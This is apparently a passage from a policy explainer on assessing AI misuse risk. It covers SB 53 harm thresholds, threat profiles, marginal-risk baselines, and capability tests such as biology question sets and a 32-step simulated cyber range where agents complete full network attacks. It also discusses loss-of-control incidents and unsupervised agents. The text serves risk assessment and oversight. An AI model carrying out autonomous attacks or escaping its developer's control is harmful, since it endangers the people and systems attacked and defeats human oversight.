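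The mention of storage matters too, because if thieves copy an unreleased model from a company's servers and use it to build a weapon, the company's storage of the model may have contributed materially.

"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, whoever receives it. A model that gives a novice undergraduate-level help with chemistry would not meet the condition, even if that help was all the novice lacked. The statute does not define "expert-level", "materially" or "serious injury", so an assessor has to choose a meaning for each and should write it down.

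The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The second exclusion could matter for the biological design tools that the law does not cover by themselves. If a general model only passes a request to such a tool, and the tool does all the scientific work, the model's developer can argue that its contribution was not material. The argument is weaker if the user could not have operated the tool without the model.

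The remaining exclusion covers information that a model outputs, if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer in California therefore cannot use this exclusion by citing a competitor's chatbot, whereas AI 800-1 includes existing AI models in the baseline. The developer can still cite a textbook or a website, which may leave a loophole if someone has posted the chatbot's answers online.

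It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to help that combines many public facts. Each fact may be publicly available even if the selection, order and answers to follow-up questions are not. The phrase "substantially similar form" suggests that the comparison should be with the help as a whole, though a court might disagree. On that reading, finding each sentence somewhere online would not be enough for a developer to show that the exclusion applies.

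### A cyberattack that people direct

The oversight condition in SB 53 applies to cyberattacks as well as to the other crimes, and both Goodwin and the Future of Privacy Forum read it that way. If criminals use a model to plan an attack, watch its progress and decide each next step, the condition is not met because they are meaningfully supervising the model. The weapons item does not apply to an ordinary computer attack. The model has not evaded its user's control either, since it is doing what the user wants. A prosecutor could argue that the model evaded the developer's control by ignoring the developer's safeguards, but in that case the criminal evaded that control, not the model.

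On the natural reading, a cyberattack that people direct falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, whatever damage it does. This is surprising, because the legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers in its findings. SB 1047 would have covered a model that provided precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, whether or not people supervised the model. Perhaps the drafters of SB 53 wanted to leave ordinary computer crime to existing criminal law, though they gave no reason in the statute.

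An agent can be instructed without being supervised. If a criminal gives an agent a list of targets and doesn't check on it for several days, the attack is not a control incident under the October guidance, because the agent is following instructions. It could count under the California statute, because the agent plausibly has no meaningful oversight. If the criminal checked every hour, the same attack might fall outside the statute, even though the harm would be no different.

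SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. However, a developer could consider only cyberattacks carried out without human supervision, report a low catastrophic risk from cyberattacks, and be correct under the statutory definition. This could mislead someone checking the assessment, who would need to ask separately about skilled criminals working with the model.

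The reporting rules have a similar imbalance. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. A single death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. Other misuse is reportable mainly when a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, so the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds apply again. New York's amended act also covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

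### Two incidents under every document

Two invented incidents illustrate the differences. In both, people deliberately use a model that the relevant laws cover.

Criminals use a model to attack a company's computer systems, supervising it throughout. The attack causes $600 million of damage and kills nobody.

An attacker makes a chemical weapon with a model's help and releases it in a public building. Sixty people are seriously injured and nobody dies.

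| Document | Harm threshold | Cyberattack, $600 million | Chemical release, 60 injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | None | Misuse | Misuse |
| October 2026 guidance | "Significant" uninstructed actions, no figure | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact that can spread at scale, no figure | Probably covered if a critical sector is disrupted | Arguable |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million for some harms | Covered if the target is critical infrastructure | Unclear |
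| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, single incident | Outside | Covered if the help was expert-level |
| RAISE Act before amendment | 100 people or $1 billion | Outside | Outside |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people or $1 billion, single incident | Outside | Probably the same as SB 53 |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Far below | Far below |

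The $600 million cyberattack does not count as catastrophic under SB 53 because the damage is too small and the criminals supervised the model. Both facts would have to change for it to qualify, for example if the agent had worked alone and caused $1.2 billion in damage. Under SB 1047, $600 million would have been enough if the attack had hit something like a power network. For another target, a lawyer would have had to rely on the clause about comparable severity.

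The cyberattack could also count as catastrophic because of deaths or injuries. If it shut down hospitals and 51 patients were seriously injured as a result, it would meet California's casualty threshold. Its classification would then depend on whether the model acted under human supervision and whether it materially contributed to the harm. An assessor who records cyber harm only in dollars would miss such a case.

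The chemical release's 60 injuries exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but if doctors decided that ten were not serious, the total would be exactly 50 and the incident would fall outside the law. The model's help must also have been expert-level and a material contribution. If the model only repeated a passage from a public textbook, the exclusion for public information would probably apply. If a careless engineer had followed the model's advice and accidentally released the same chemical, causing the same 60 injuries, the weapons item would not apply because there would be no weapon. AI 800-1 would also exclude the accident.

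The EU results depend on a judgement about the model that one incident does not settle. The Act's test concerns risks that can spread at scale. Sixty injuries in one building are evidence of a much larger risk if the model would give the same chemical help to anyone who asked, but they are weak evidence if the attacker was already a skilled chemist and got little from the model. Competent assessors could therefore reach different answers, which is why the table uses "arguable".

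Both incidents fall far below OpenAI's figures for severe harm. The cyberattack would have to be more than 300 times as costly to reach $200 billion. The incidents could still matter under OpenAI's framework, which uses these figures to decide which capabilities to track, because a smaller attack may show that a model has one of those capabilities. But a company's statement that a model poses no risk of "severe harm" and a legal finding that it poses a "catastrophic risk" could both be correct.

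### The case for numbers

The strongest reason for a numerical threshold is that it lets a company set an unacceptable level of risk before seeing any results. The second draft of AI 800-1 no longer asks developers to set such a level in advance, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, objected. Its first request, in *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), was that NIST recommend that companies determine unacceptable risk levels before they measure the risk. The published summary does not insist that these levels be numerical. Numbers would work best, though, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model can reinterpret "severe" far more easily than a threshold of 50 people.

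Numbers also let outsiders compare companies. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, so a company can claim to meet commitments like its competitors' while applying a weaker test. They propose a common minimum that any company could exceed. The companies already accepted part of this principle in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, where they agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

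An auditor has little to check when a harm threshold has no figure. Google DeepMind's "severe scale" could include or exclude $600 million of damage, and nobody outside the company could prove either reading wrong.

### The case against them

SB 53 sets a casualty threshold of 50 people but gives no number for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Under the same threshold, one developer might treat a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such harm as material and another might dismiss it. Differing interpretations of "material" could easily matter more than whether the threshold is 50 people or 100.

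No one can forecast casualties precisely. The same chemical release might injure five people or five hundred, depending on the weather and who is in the building. An assessor who reports that a scenario "exceeds 50 casualties" has usually picked one point in a very wide range. Reporting the range and the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold is more informative.

The paired figures also imply strange exchange rates between casualties and dollars. If 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion, each one is equivalent to $20 million. OpenAI's figures, taken as 2,000 people and $200 billion, give $100 million per person. Both pairs count a death and a serious injury equally. The drafters probably chose round numbers and didn't intend this division, so the figures are a poor basis for converting deaths into dollars.

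A more serious objection is that high thresholds leave out harms that are individually small but very common. AI 800-1 covers sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent, and describes both as current harms. No single image is likely to injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A model could help make such images of 10,000 people and still contribute nothing to catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 defines it. This is a fair choice of scope, since SB 53 was never meant to be the only law on AI harm. But it is a mistake to cite a low catastrophic risk as evidence that a model's overall misuse risk is low.

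Fraud and cybercrime have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 of $16.6 billion in reported losses from 859,532 complaints. That is about $19,000 per complaint, so roughly 52,000 average complaints would add up to $1 billion. SB 53 does not specify whether one automated campaign against 52,000 people counts as a single incident or 52,000. SB 1047 was clearer, since it referred to a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure.

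Counting damage by incident can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model contributes to 20 unsupervised cyberattacks a year, each causing $100 million of damage, and another contributes to one $1.1 billion attack every ten years. Only the second model meets SB 53's threshold, although the first causes about 18 times as much damage in an average year ($2 billion compared with $110 million).

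There are still reasons to count single incidents. One disaster can overwhelm hospitals and emergency services that could handle the same number of injuries spread over a year, and insurers and police are used to a steady flow of smaller losses. It is also easier to establish a model's part in one large attack than in thousands of small ones.

Anterola and colleagues use the statutory amounts as a benchmark for annual expected harm, but they acknowledge that the two are not fully comparable, partly because the statute counts property damage from one incident. An annual estimate of $1.5 billion therefore does not show that a model poses a catastrophic risk under California's $1 billion threshold. An assessor would also need the probability that a single incident exceeds $1 billion, which cannot be worked out from an annual total.

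## Describing the threat and choosing a baseline

A harm threshold specifies only how much damage matters. To describe how a model could contribute to that damage, an assessor writes a threat profile, a scenario in which a particular kind of person uses the model for a particular harmful purpose. The assessor also has to choose a baseline, which is what that person could have done without the model. The same test result can look like a large increase in risk or almost none, depending on the baseline.

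### What goes into a threat profile

In Practice 1.2 of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to list their threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile identifies

- the actor or actors who might misuse the model;
- the chain of tasks that leads to harm;
- how the model's abilities bear on each task;
- the harm that results.

In Practice 1.3, developers estimate the likelihood and size of that harm, considering existing barriers, how many people might want to cause it, and what tools they already have.

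The chain of tasks is probably the most useful part to write out in full, because the model may help with only some of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to look for the stages of an attack where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage.

It is harder to check whether the list of profiles is complete than whether any one profile is sensible, because nobody tests for a threat they haven't listed. The institute suggests that developers record how they chose their profiles, why they think the list is broad enough and how they will update it.

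### A cyber profile and a biological profile

These two invented profiles leave out all technical detail.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal gang that wants money and relies on bought tools | One person with little expertise and little money |
| Chain of tasks | Choose a company, break in, disrupt its systems, demand payment | Plan, acquire a known biological agent, release it |
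| Where the model may help | Slow work, and work beyond the gang's skills | Scientific explanation and problem-solving |
| Barriers that remain | Detection systems, backups, police | Facilities, materials, checks by suppliers |
| Harm | Lost income and interrupted services, possibly injuries | Illness and death, possibly spreading |
| Baseline | Existing attack software, search engines, older models | Textbooks, search engines, older models |

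For cyber misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three ways a model could increase harm. "Automation" lets an attacker carry out more attacks with the same resources, "attainment" makes each attack more likely to succeed, and "accessibility" lets more people carry out attacks. The gang in the table could benefit from automation and attainment, but a profile about accessibility would need an actor who can't yet carry out an attack.

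In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If nothing else changes, the marginal risk is a quarter of the harm that this kind of attack already causes. It could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

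A good profile also specifies how reliable the model has to be. If an attacker can try thousands of times without consequence, a model that usually fails is still useful. The attacker may get only one attempt against a closely watched target.

Most of the analysis in the biological profile concerns barriers, which the institute divides into technical (such as missing scientific skills), operational (such as facilities, money and customer screening) and motivational (such as fear of being identified or a belief that the project is too difficult). A model can explain science but can't supply a laboratory, so the potential harm may still be limited if someone overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones. A model might also make the project seem more manageable, an effect that is easy to overlook because a test of scientific knowledge would not measure it.

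The effect also depends on the actor. The institute suggests separate profiles for organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with limited expertise, and treats states separately. In some scenarios, a trained scientist may already be likely to succeed without the model, so the model adds little to the risk even if the scientist uses it every day.

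The institute suggests that companies might publish their actor categories and general method, but be careful about sharing detailed biological scenarios or the risk estimates for them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can often check only whether a profile has all its parts, and have to trust the company about their contents.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for comparing a model with what already exists. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download, and they wanted to know how much risk these add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The steps are:

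1. Identify the threat, including the type of misuse, the likely actors and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, like spam filters, or legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, because defences can change too.
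6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers applied the method to two cases and reached quite different results. For fake intimate images, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with photo-editing software for years, and a bot on Telegram had already generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But once a user had fine-tuned an open model to depict a specific person, people without any skill could easily produce the images. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was no longer realistic, although platforms could still act against the images.

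Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could also use AI, with better access to their own systems. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in finding vulnerabilities this way with open models. Their conclusion depended on defenders keeping their lead in tools and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence.

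They also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk to society. They therefore concluded in February 2024 that the evidence was thin, but did not conclude that the risk was small.

That difference matters because people can use thin evidence to support either side. Missing studies favour release if developers may release a model unless somebody proves a marginal risk, but they favour delay if developers must first show that the marginal risk is low. The framework doesn't settle who has to supply the evidence. Among its other acknowledged limits, it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

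US agencies soon took up the idea. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, also part of the Commerce Department, used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights and recommended that the government monitor the evidence rather than restrict open models for now. In the second draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute extended marginal risk to every model in scope, open or closed. Its Practice 1.3 largely overlaps with the six steps, but the institute asks how much risk the model itself adds to a baseline that includes existing AI models, whereas Kapoor and colleagues mainly asked how much risk open release adds.

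### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 judgement about cyber risk is now the most outdated. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated company network in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps to carry out a full attack. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. In 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview each averaged 22. No earlier model had completed the whole attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in two out of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six out of ten.

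Part of that improvement comes from how the models were tested, because GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget. The test also used a simulated network, without the staff who would watch for intruders at a real company. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Mythos Preview is an open model, so these results do not directly contradict what Kapoor and colleagues said about open models.

They do undermine the reasoning, though. In 2024 it was fair to compare a language model with the vulnerability scanners attackers already had, but a scanner that finds flaws does not go on to carry out a 32-step attack. Anterola and colleagues also cite a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Defenders can use such a system too, so it doesn't show which side gains more, but the 2024 assumption of a stable balance between attackers and defenders now needs evidence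 of its own.

In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found no significant advantage from using a model over internet access. Developers have since become less confident of this. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for help with known weapons. However, that judgement concerns the model's capability and does not measure how much it adds to real-world risk.

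### Company thresholds as compressed threat profiles

Companies mostly set out their threat profiles in their capability thresholds, which state an actor, a task and sometimes a baseline in a sentence or two. The wording below comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which contains Google DeepMind's thresholds, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI document is the oldest, but OpenAI was still applying its framework in August 2026, when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

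| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI High, cyber | None named | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | None given |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | None named, and little or no human help needed | Develop working exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | None given |
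| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with severe harm | No generative AI |
| Google cyber uplift level 1 | None named | High-impact cyberattack with severe harm | No generative AI |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a known type of chemical or biological weapon | None given |
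| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's biological threshold is the most complete of these. It requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use of 2021 tools, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter. 2021 is a convenient baseline because it predates ChatGPT, although text-generating models already existed.

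OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do but do not specify who is using it or what baseline to compare it with. The High threshold refers to removing "existing bottlenecks". Read literally, this means that once one model has removed a bottleneck, the next equally capable model would not qualify because the bottleneck is already gone. OpenAI presumably does not mean this, but a fixed date like the one in its biological threshold would have avoided the ambiguity.

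For weapons risks, Google defines actors by their resources and doesn't mention expertise, so an expert chemist with few resources could fit its profile but not OpenAI's. A test with science undergraduates therefore suits the OpenAI and CB-1 thresholds better than Google's. Google also refers to "reference scenarios", so anyone checking an assessment needs the scenarios as well as the threshold. In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for weapons risks that are significant but not severe. All its misuse thresholds, including an exploratory one for harmful manipulation, use the baseline without generative AI.

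CB-1 covers a model that can "significantly help" its users, but Anthropic does not state the baseline for measuring that help. An assessor could count all the useful help the model provides, or only what a search engine does not. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends a safety argument in which developers show that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not specify a baseline for that comparison either.

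CB-2 describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 previously focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. The change seems to be more than a clarification, because a model that could help such a team a great deal but could not replace a leading specialist would have been more likely to meet the old wording than the new one.

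The table has no cyber row for Anthropic because the company's policy sets no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that an earlier version of the policy postponed the decision and that version 3.0 dropped the category. The omission is striking because Anthropic withheld a model from the public over its cyber capabilities. Assessors therefore have no Anthropic wording to compare with OpenAI's or Google's.

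### One test result with two baselines

Suppose an assessor gives people a proxy task, a safe task that requires many of the same abilities as the dangerous one. In this invented example, 12% succeed with a new model, 4% with internet search and 10% with an older open model.

uplift over internet search = 12% ÷ 4% = 3

uplift over the older model = 12% ÷ 10% = 1.2

Depending on the baseline, the new model either triples the success rate, adding eight successes per hundred attempts, or raises it by a fifth, adding two. A company could truthfully publish either result, and the choice would give readers very different impressions of the model.

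An uplift of 3 measures how much AI has helped in total since people had only a search engine, while an uplift of 1.2 measures what the new release changes, provided the people in the threat profile would have used the older model. An assessor should check this, because someone with little technical skill may not know how to run an open model or may not have the hardware. For that person, internet search could be the right baseline.

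The older model's openness also matters. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so the 10% success rate will remain. If the older model were closed, its developer could withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, and the baseline might fall back towards 4%.

### How small improvements add up

The older model raised the success rate from 4% to 10%, an uplift of 2.5. It may have done so without anyone noticing a large jump. Suppose it was the fifth in a series of models, each 1.2 times better than the one before:

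| | Success rate | Uplift over the previous row | Uplift over internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 4.0% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 4.8% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Model 2 | 5.8% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Model 3 | 6.9% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Model 4 | 8.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Model 5 | 10.0% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The total increase is a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. If a company's rule is to strengthen its safeguards when a model doubles the success rate, comparing each model with its predecessor will never trigger the rule, while comparing each with internet search will trigger it at the fourth model. The new model, with its 12% success rate, is the sixth in the series and would also pass as a minor improvement over its predecessor.

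The total is the same if each model comes from a different developer, and each developer can correctly report a small uplift over the best model already available.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Using a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, instead of a moving one, such as the best model available on the day of release, prevents this drift. A serious argument for the moving baseline is that a developer should be responsible only for what its own release adds. If the company in the example withholds its new model, attackers can still use the older one and succeed 10% of the time. Withholding the new model therefore prevents two successes per hundred attempts, but it also denies legitimate users the model's benefits.

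This argument works well for a single release decision but less well as a general rule, because it makes responsibility depend on timing. Suppose that two companies finish equally capable models in the same month and that attackers previously had only internet search. If the first company's release triples the attackers' success rate, the second company's release a week later adds nothing, although its model is just as dangerous. Each company would rather release second, and each can also argue that the other is about to release anyway.

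The least careful developer may also end up setting the standard for everyone. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in which weak thresholds at one company put pressure on the others. In its previous policy, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. It now argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its current policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

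Google uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a threshold and needs a closer look. When it decides whether to release a model that has reached one, it may also consider what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the marginal risk of its own release likely to be low and may accept it.

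This division of labour seems reasonable, as long as the company reports both comparisons. In the example, a regulator could see from the uplift of 3 that the total risk had grown and that the industry might need better safeguards. The uplift of 1.2 would show how little one company could achieve by holding back. If the company published only the 1.2, the regulator couldn't see that the total risk had grown. California's SB 53 partly limits this, because its exclusion for public information doesn't let a developer cite another foundation model as the source.

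A fixed baseline also becomes less useful with age. Once almost every new model far outperforms the tools of 2021, comparing models with those tools no longer helps an assessor tell the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. Cancelling a release also wouldn't remove the other tools that have become available since 2021. An assessor could keep the old baseline to track the total increase in risk and add a recent one to compare new models with each other.

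It is also difficult to test people against a past baseline, because nobody can give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. Today's search engines often include AI-generated answers, and many of the pages they return contain AI-generated text. If that material helps the control group, the experiment will understate the uplift over 2021 tools, and a model could appear to fall short of a threshold it has crossed.

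## Testing what the model can do

After writing the threat profiles and choosing the baselines, an assessor can test whether the model has the abilities those profiles depend on. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with automated or other inexpensive tests, which may show that a dangerous ability is absent. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk, the developer runs more expensive and precise tests. For biology, this could mean starting with written questions and ending with a laboratory study in which people follow the model's advice.

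It makes sense to run the easy tests first because failing one is more informative than passing it. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, it is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult project, and the developer can reasonably stop there. The developer has to keep testing a model that answers them all, because it might still be little help to the novice.

The institute asks developers to test a model during training, after training and again once it is part of a product, because the model may fail a task by itself but complete it with the right software.

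### How AI 800-1 classifies tests

Appendix C of AI 800-1 sorts tests by five features.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Environment | Fixed questions; questions with tools; a computer the model can operate; conversation with people; physical work; a simulation |
| Grading | A known correct answer; an expert or AI grader using a rubric; a measurable effect, such as whether a program works |
| Autonomy | The model alone; a person working with the model |
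| Conclusion | Absolute performance; performance relative to another model or to people |
| Closeness to the misuse task | Nearly the same task; a safe proxy; one step of the task; a task needing similar abilities; a simpler task |

A test can be realistic in one respect and not in another. For example, participants in a study may work in a real laboratory but with a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. By contrast, an authorised attempt to break into a company's computers is almost exactly what a criminal would do.

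Grading involves a similar compromise. A computer can mark multiple-choice questions cheaply and without dispute, but few dangerous tasks resemble them. Longer answers must be graded against a rubric, either by an expert or by another AI model, though the institute warns that using a model can introduce further error.

The institute thinks only tests that closely represent real misuse can justify a conclusion about absolute performance. Other tests are better for comparing a model with people or with earlier models. If a new model does no better than one that people have used widely without trouble, that is some reassurance, as long as the developer has checked what the earlier model's users did.

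### Biology questions and protocol troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology lab work, the kind a researcher might discuss with an experienced colleague after a failed experiment. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a text-only subset of the test, with an expert baseline of 21.1%. A model could score twice that and still get most of the questions wrong.

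The test leaves out much of what makes laboratory work hard. Each question already describes the problem, so the model doesn't have to notice it, and nobody has to carry out the advice. The text-only subset doesn't test whether a model can interpret a photograph of a result. The test also doesn't cover operational barriers, such as facilities and materials.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench covers similar practical knowledge but uses procedures that are not available online. OpenAI describes it in the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model). Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing at least several steps in any they had adapted from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in all, each describing a mistake and the failed result.

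Twelve other PhD scientists took the test. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for models. With only 12 people, that figure depends mostly on the top two or three scores, so a different panel could easily have produced a different threshold.

Leading models now do better than experts on many written tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from AI, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The later version beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed-question tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. These tests may still help rank models, but they can't show that a leading model falls short of an expert.

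The results were less clear when GPT-5.5 carried out tasks instead of answering questions. It did well on one set of tasks but did not surpass models already on the market. It refused so many tasks in another set that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's biological abilities relevant to national security compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse.

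Models still fail some narrower tests, though the failures can be hard to interpret. In one OpenAI test, the model must identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 50% because errors accumulate over the steps of an experiment. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, even though it needed only one success in four attempts to pass.

Picking a single candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so the score is less reassuring than it looks. The model was not told how many candidates were correct, so it may have chosen several or none. The score probably reflects the model's approach to the question as well as its knowledge of proteins, and an assessor should read the answers before relying on the score.

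OpenAI also decided in advance to investigate if a model's score for general biochemistry rose by 30% over its predecessor's. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, compared with 30.97% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%, about 8 percentage points above GPT-5.4, or 27% in relative terms. OpenAI evidently means percentage points, which makes the threshold much harder to reach. Two successive models could each gain 29 points, taking the score from 31% to 89%, without triggering an investigation.

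### The 32-step cyber range

Many short cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI now reports only the professional-level exercises, and GPT-5.5 has saturated those too, scoring so close to the maximum that they can't measure further improvement. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, argues in *Introducing SOLVE+* that evaluators therefore need both scenarios that link many tasks and harder single tasks.

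GPT-5.5 did much worse in Irregular's tests when it had to link tasks. It succeeded 98% of the time on single tasks that simulated network attacks. On longer scenarios, it solved 7 out of 11, with an average success rate of 26%. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* claims that single-task tests underestimate operational risk because they hide a model's failure to link tasks. That seems backwards, since hiding a weakness should make a model look more dangerous than it is.

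Anterola and colleagues compared models using a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated network (or cyber range) that the UK AI Security Institute built. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack runs from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the institute records how many steps the model completes before it runs out of tokens.

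The table gives results up to July 2026, when the institute reported on two open-weight models in UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Model | Runs and token limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 | 10 runs, 10 million | No full attack; GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps |
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 runs up to 10 million, 5 up to 100 million | No full attack |
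| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 runs up to 10 million, 5 up to 100 million | No full attack |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 runs, 100 million | No full attack |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 runs, 100 million | No full attack; 16 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 runs, 100 million | 3 full attacks; 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 runs, 100 million | 1, 2 or 3 full attacks, depending on the report |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 10 runs, up to 100 million | 6 full attacks |
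| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 10 runs, 100 million | About as far as Opus 4.5; stalled around step 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | 10 runs, 100 million | Not as far as Sonnet 4.5 |

The simulated network has no active defenders and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. The UK institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had been given access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Anterola and colleagues, who propose a safety trigger based partly on this range, likewise say that it is not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime.

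Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the simpler tests are now too easy for models, so assessments probably need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They acknowledge that these tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A model might beat one security team but not another, which makes it harder to compare models tested at different times.

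### Why the counts differ

Mythos Preview's result changed because the institute received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. The first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 out of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 out of 10. The average of 22 steps is from the first checkpoint, not the newer one.

The counts for GPT-5.5 are harder to explain. OpenAI's system card reports that the model completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. At the end of April 2026 the institute published a count of 2 out of 10, which Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. In May the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised the count to 3 out of 10 without explaining the change.

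Other scores suggest that the first change arose because the institute retested GPT-5.5, perhaps in a different version, and did not just change the scoring. GPT-5.5's success rate on the institute's expert-level single tasks also rose, from 66.7% in OpenAI's system card to 71.4% in the published results, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 52.4%. OpenAI had given the institute two versions of GPT-5.5 to test, one representing the launch model and one with fewer refusals.

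A different version of the model might also explain the increase from 2 to 3. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the institute's May chart as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but the institute's text refers only to GPT-5.5. If the chart shows a specialised version, the two counts are for different models. The institute's text does not confirm this, and chance could also produce all three counts.

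### What ten runs can show

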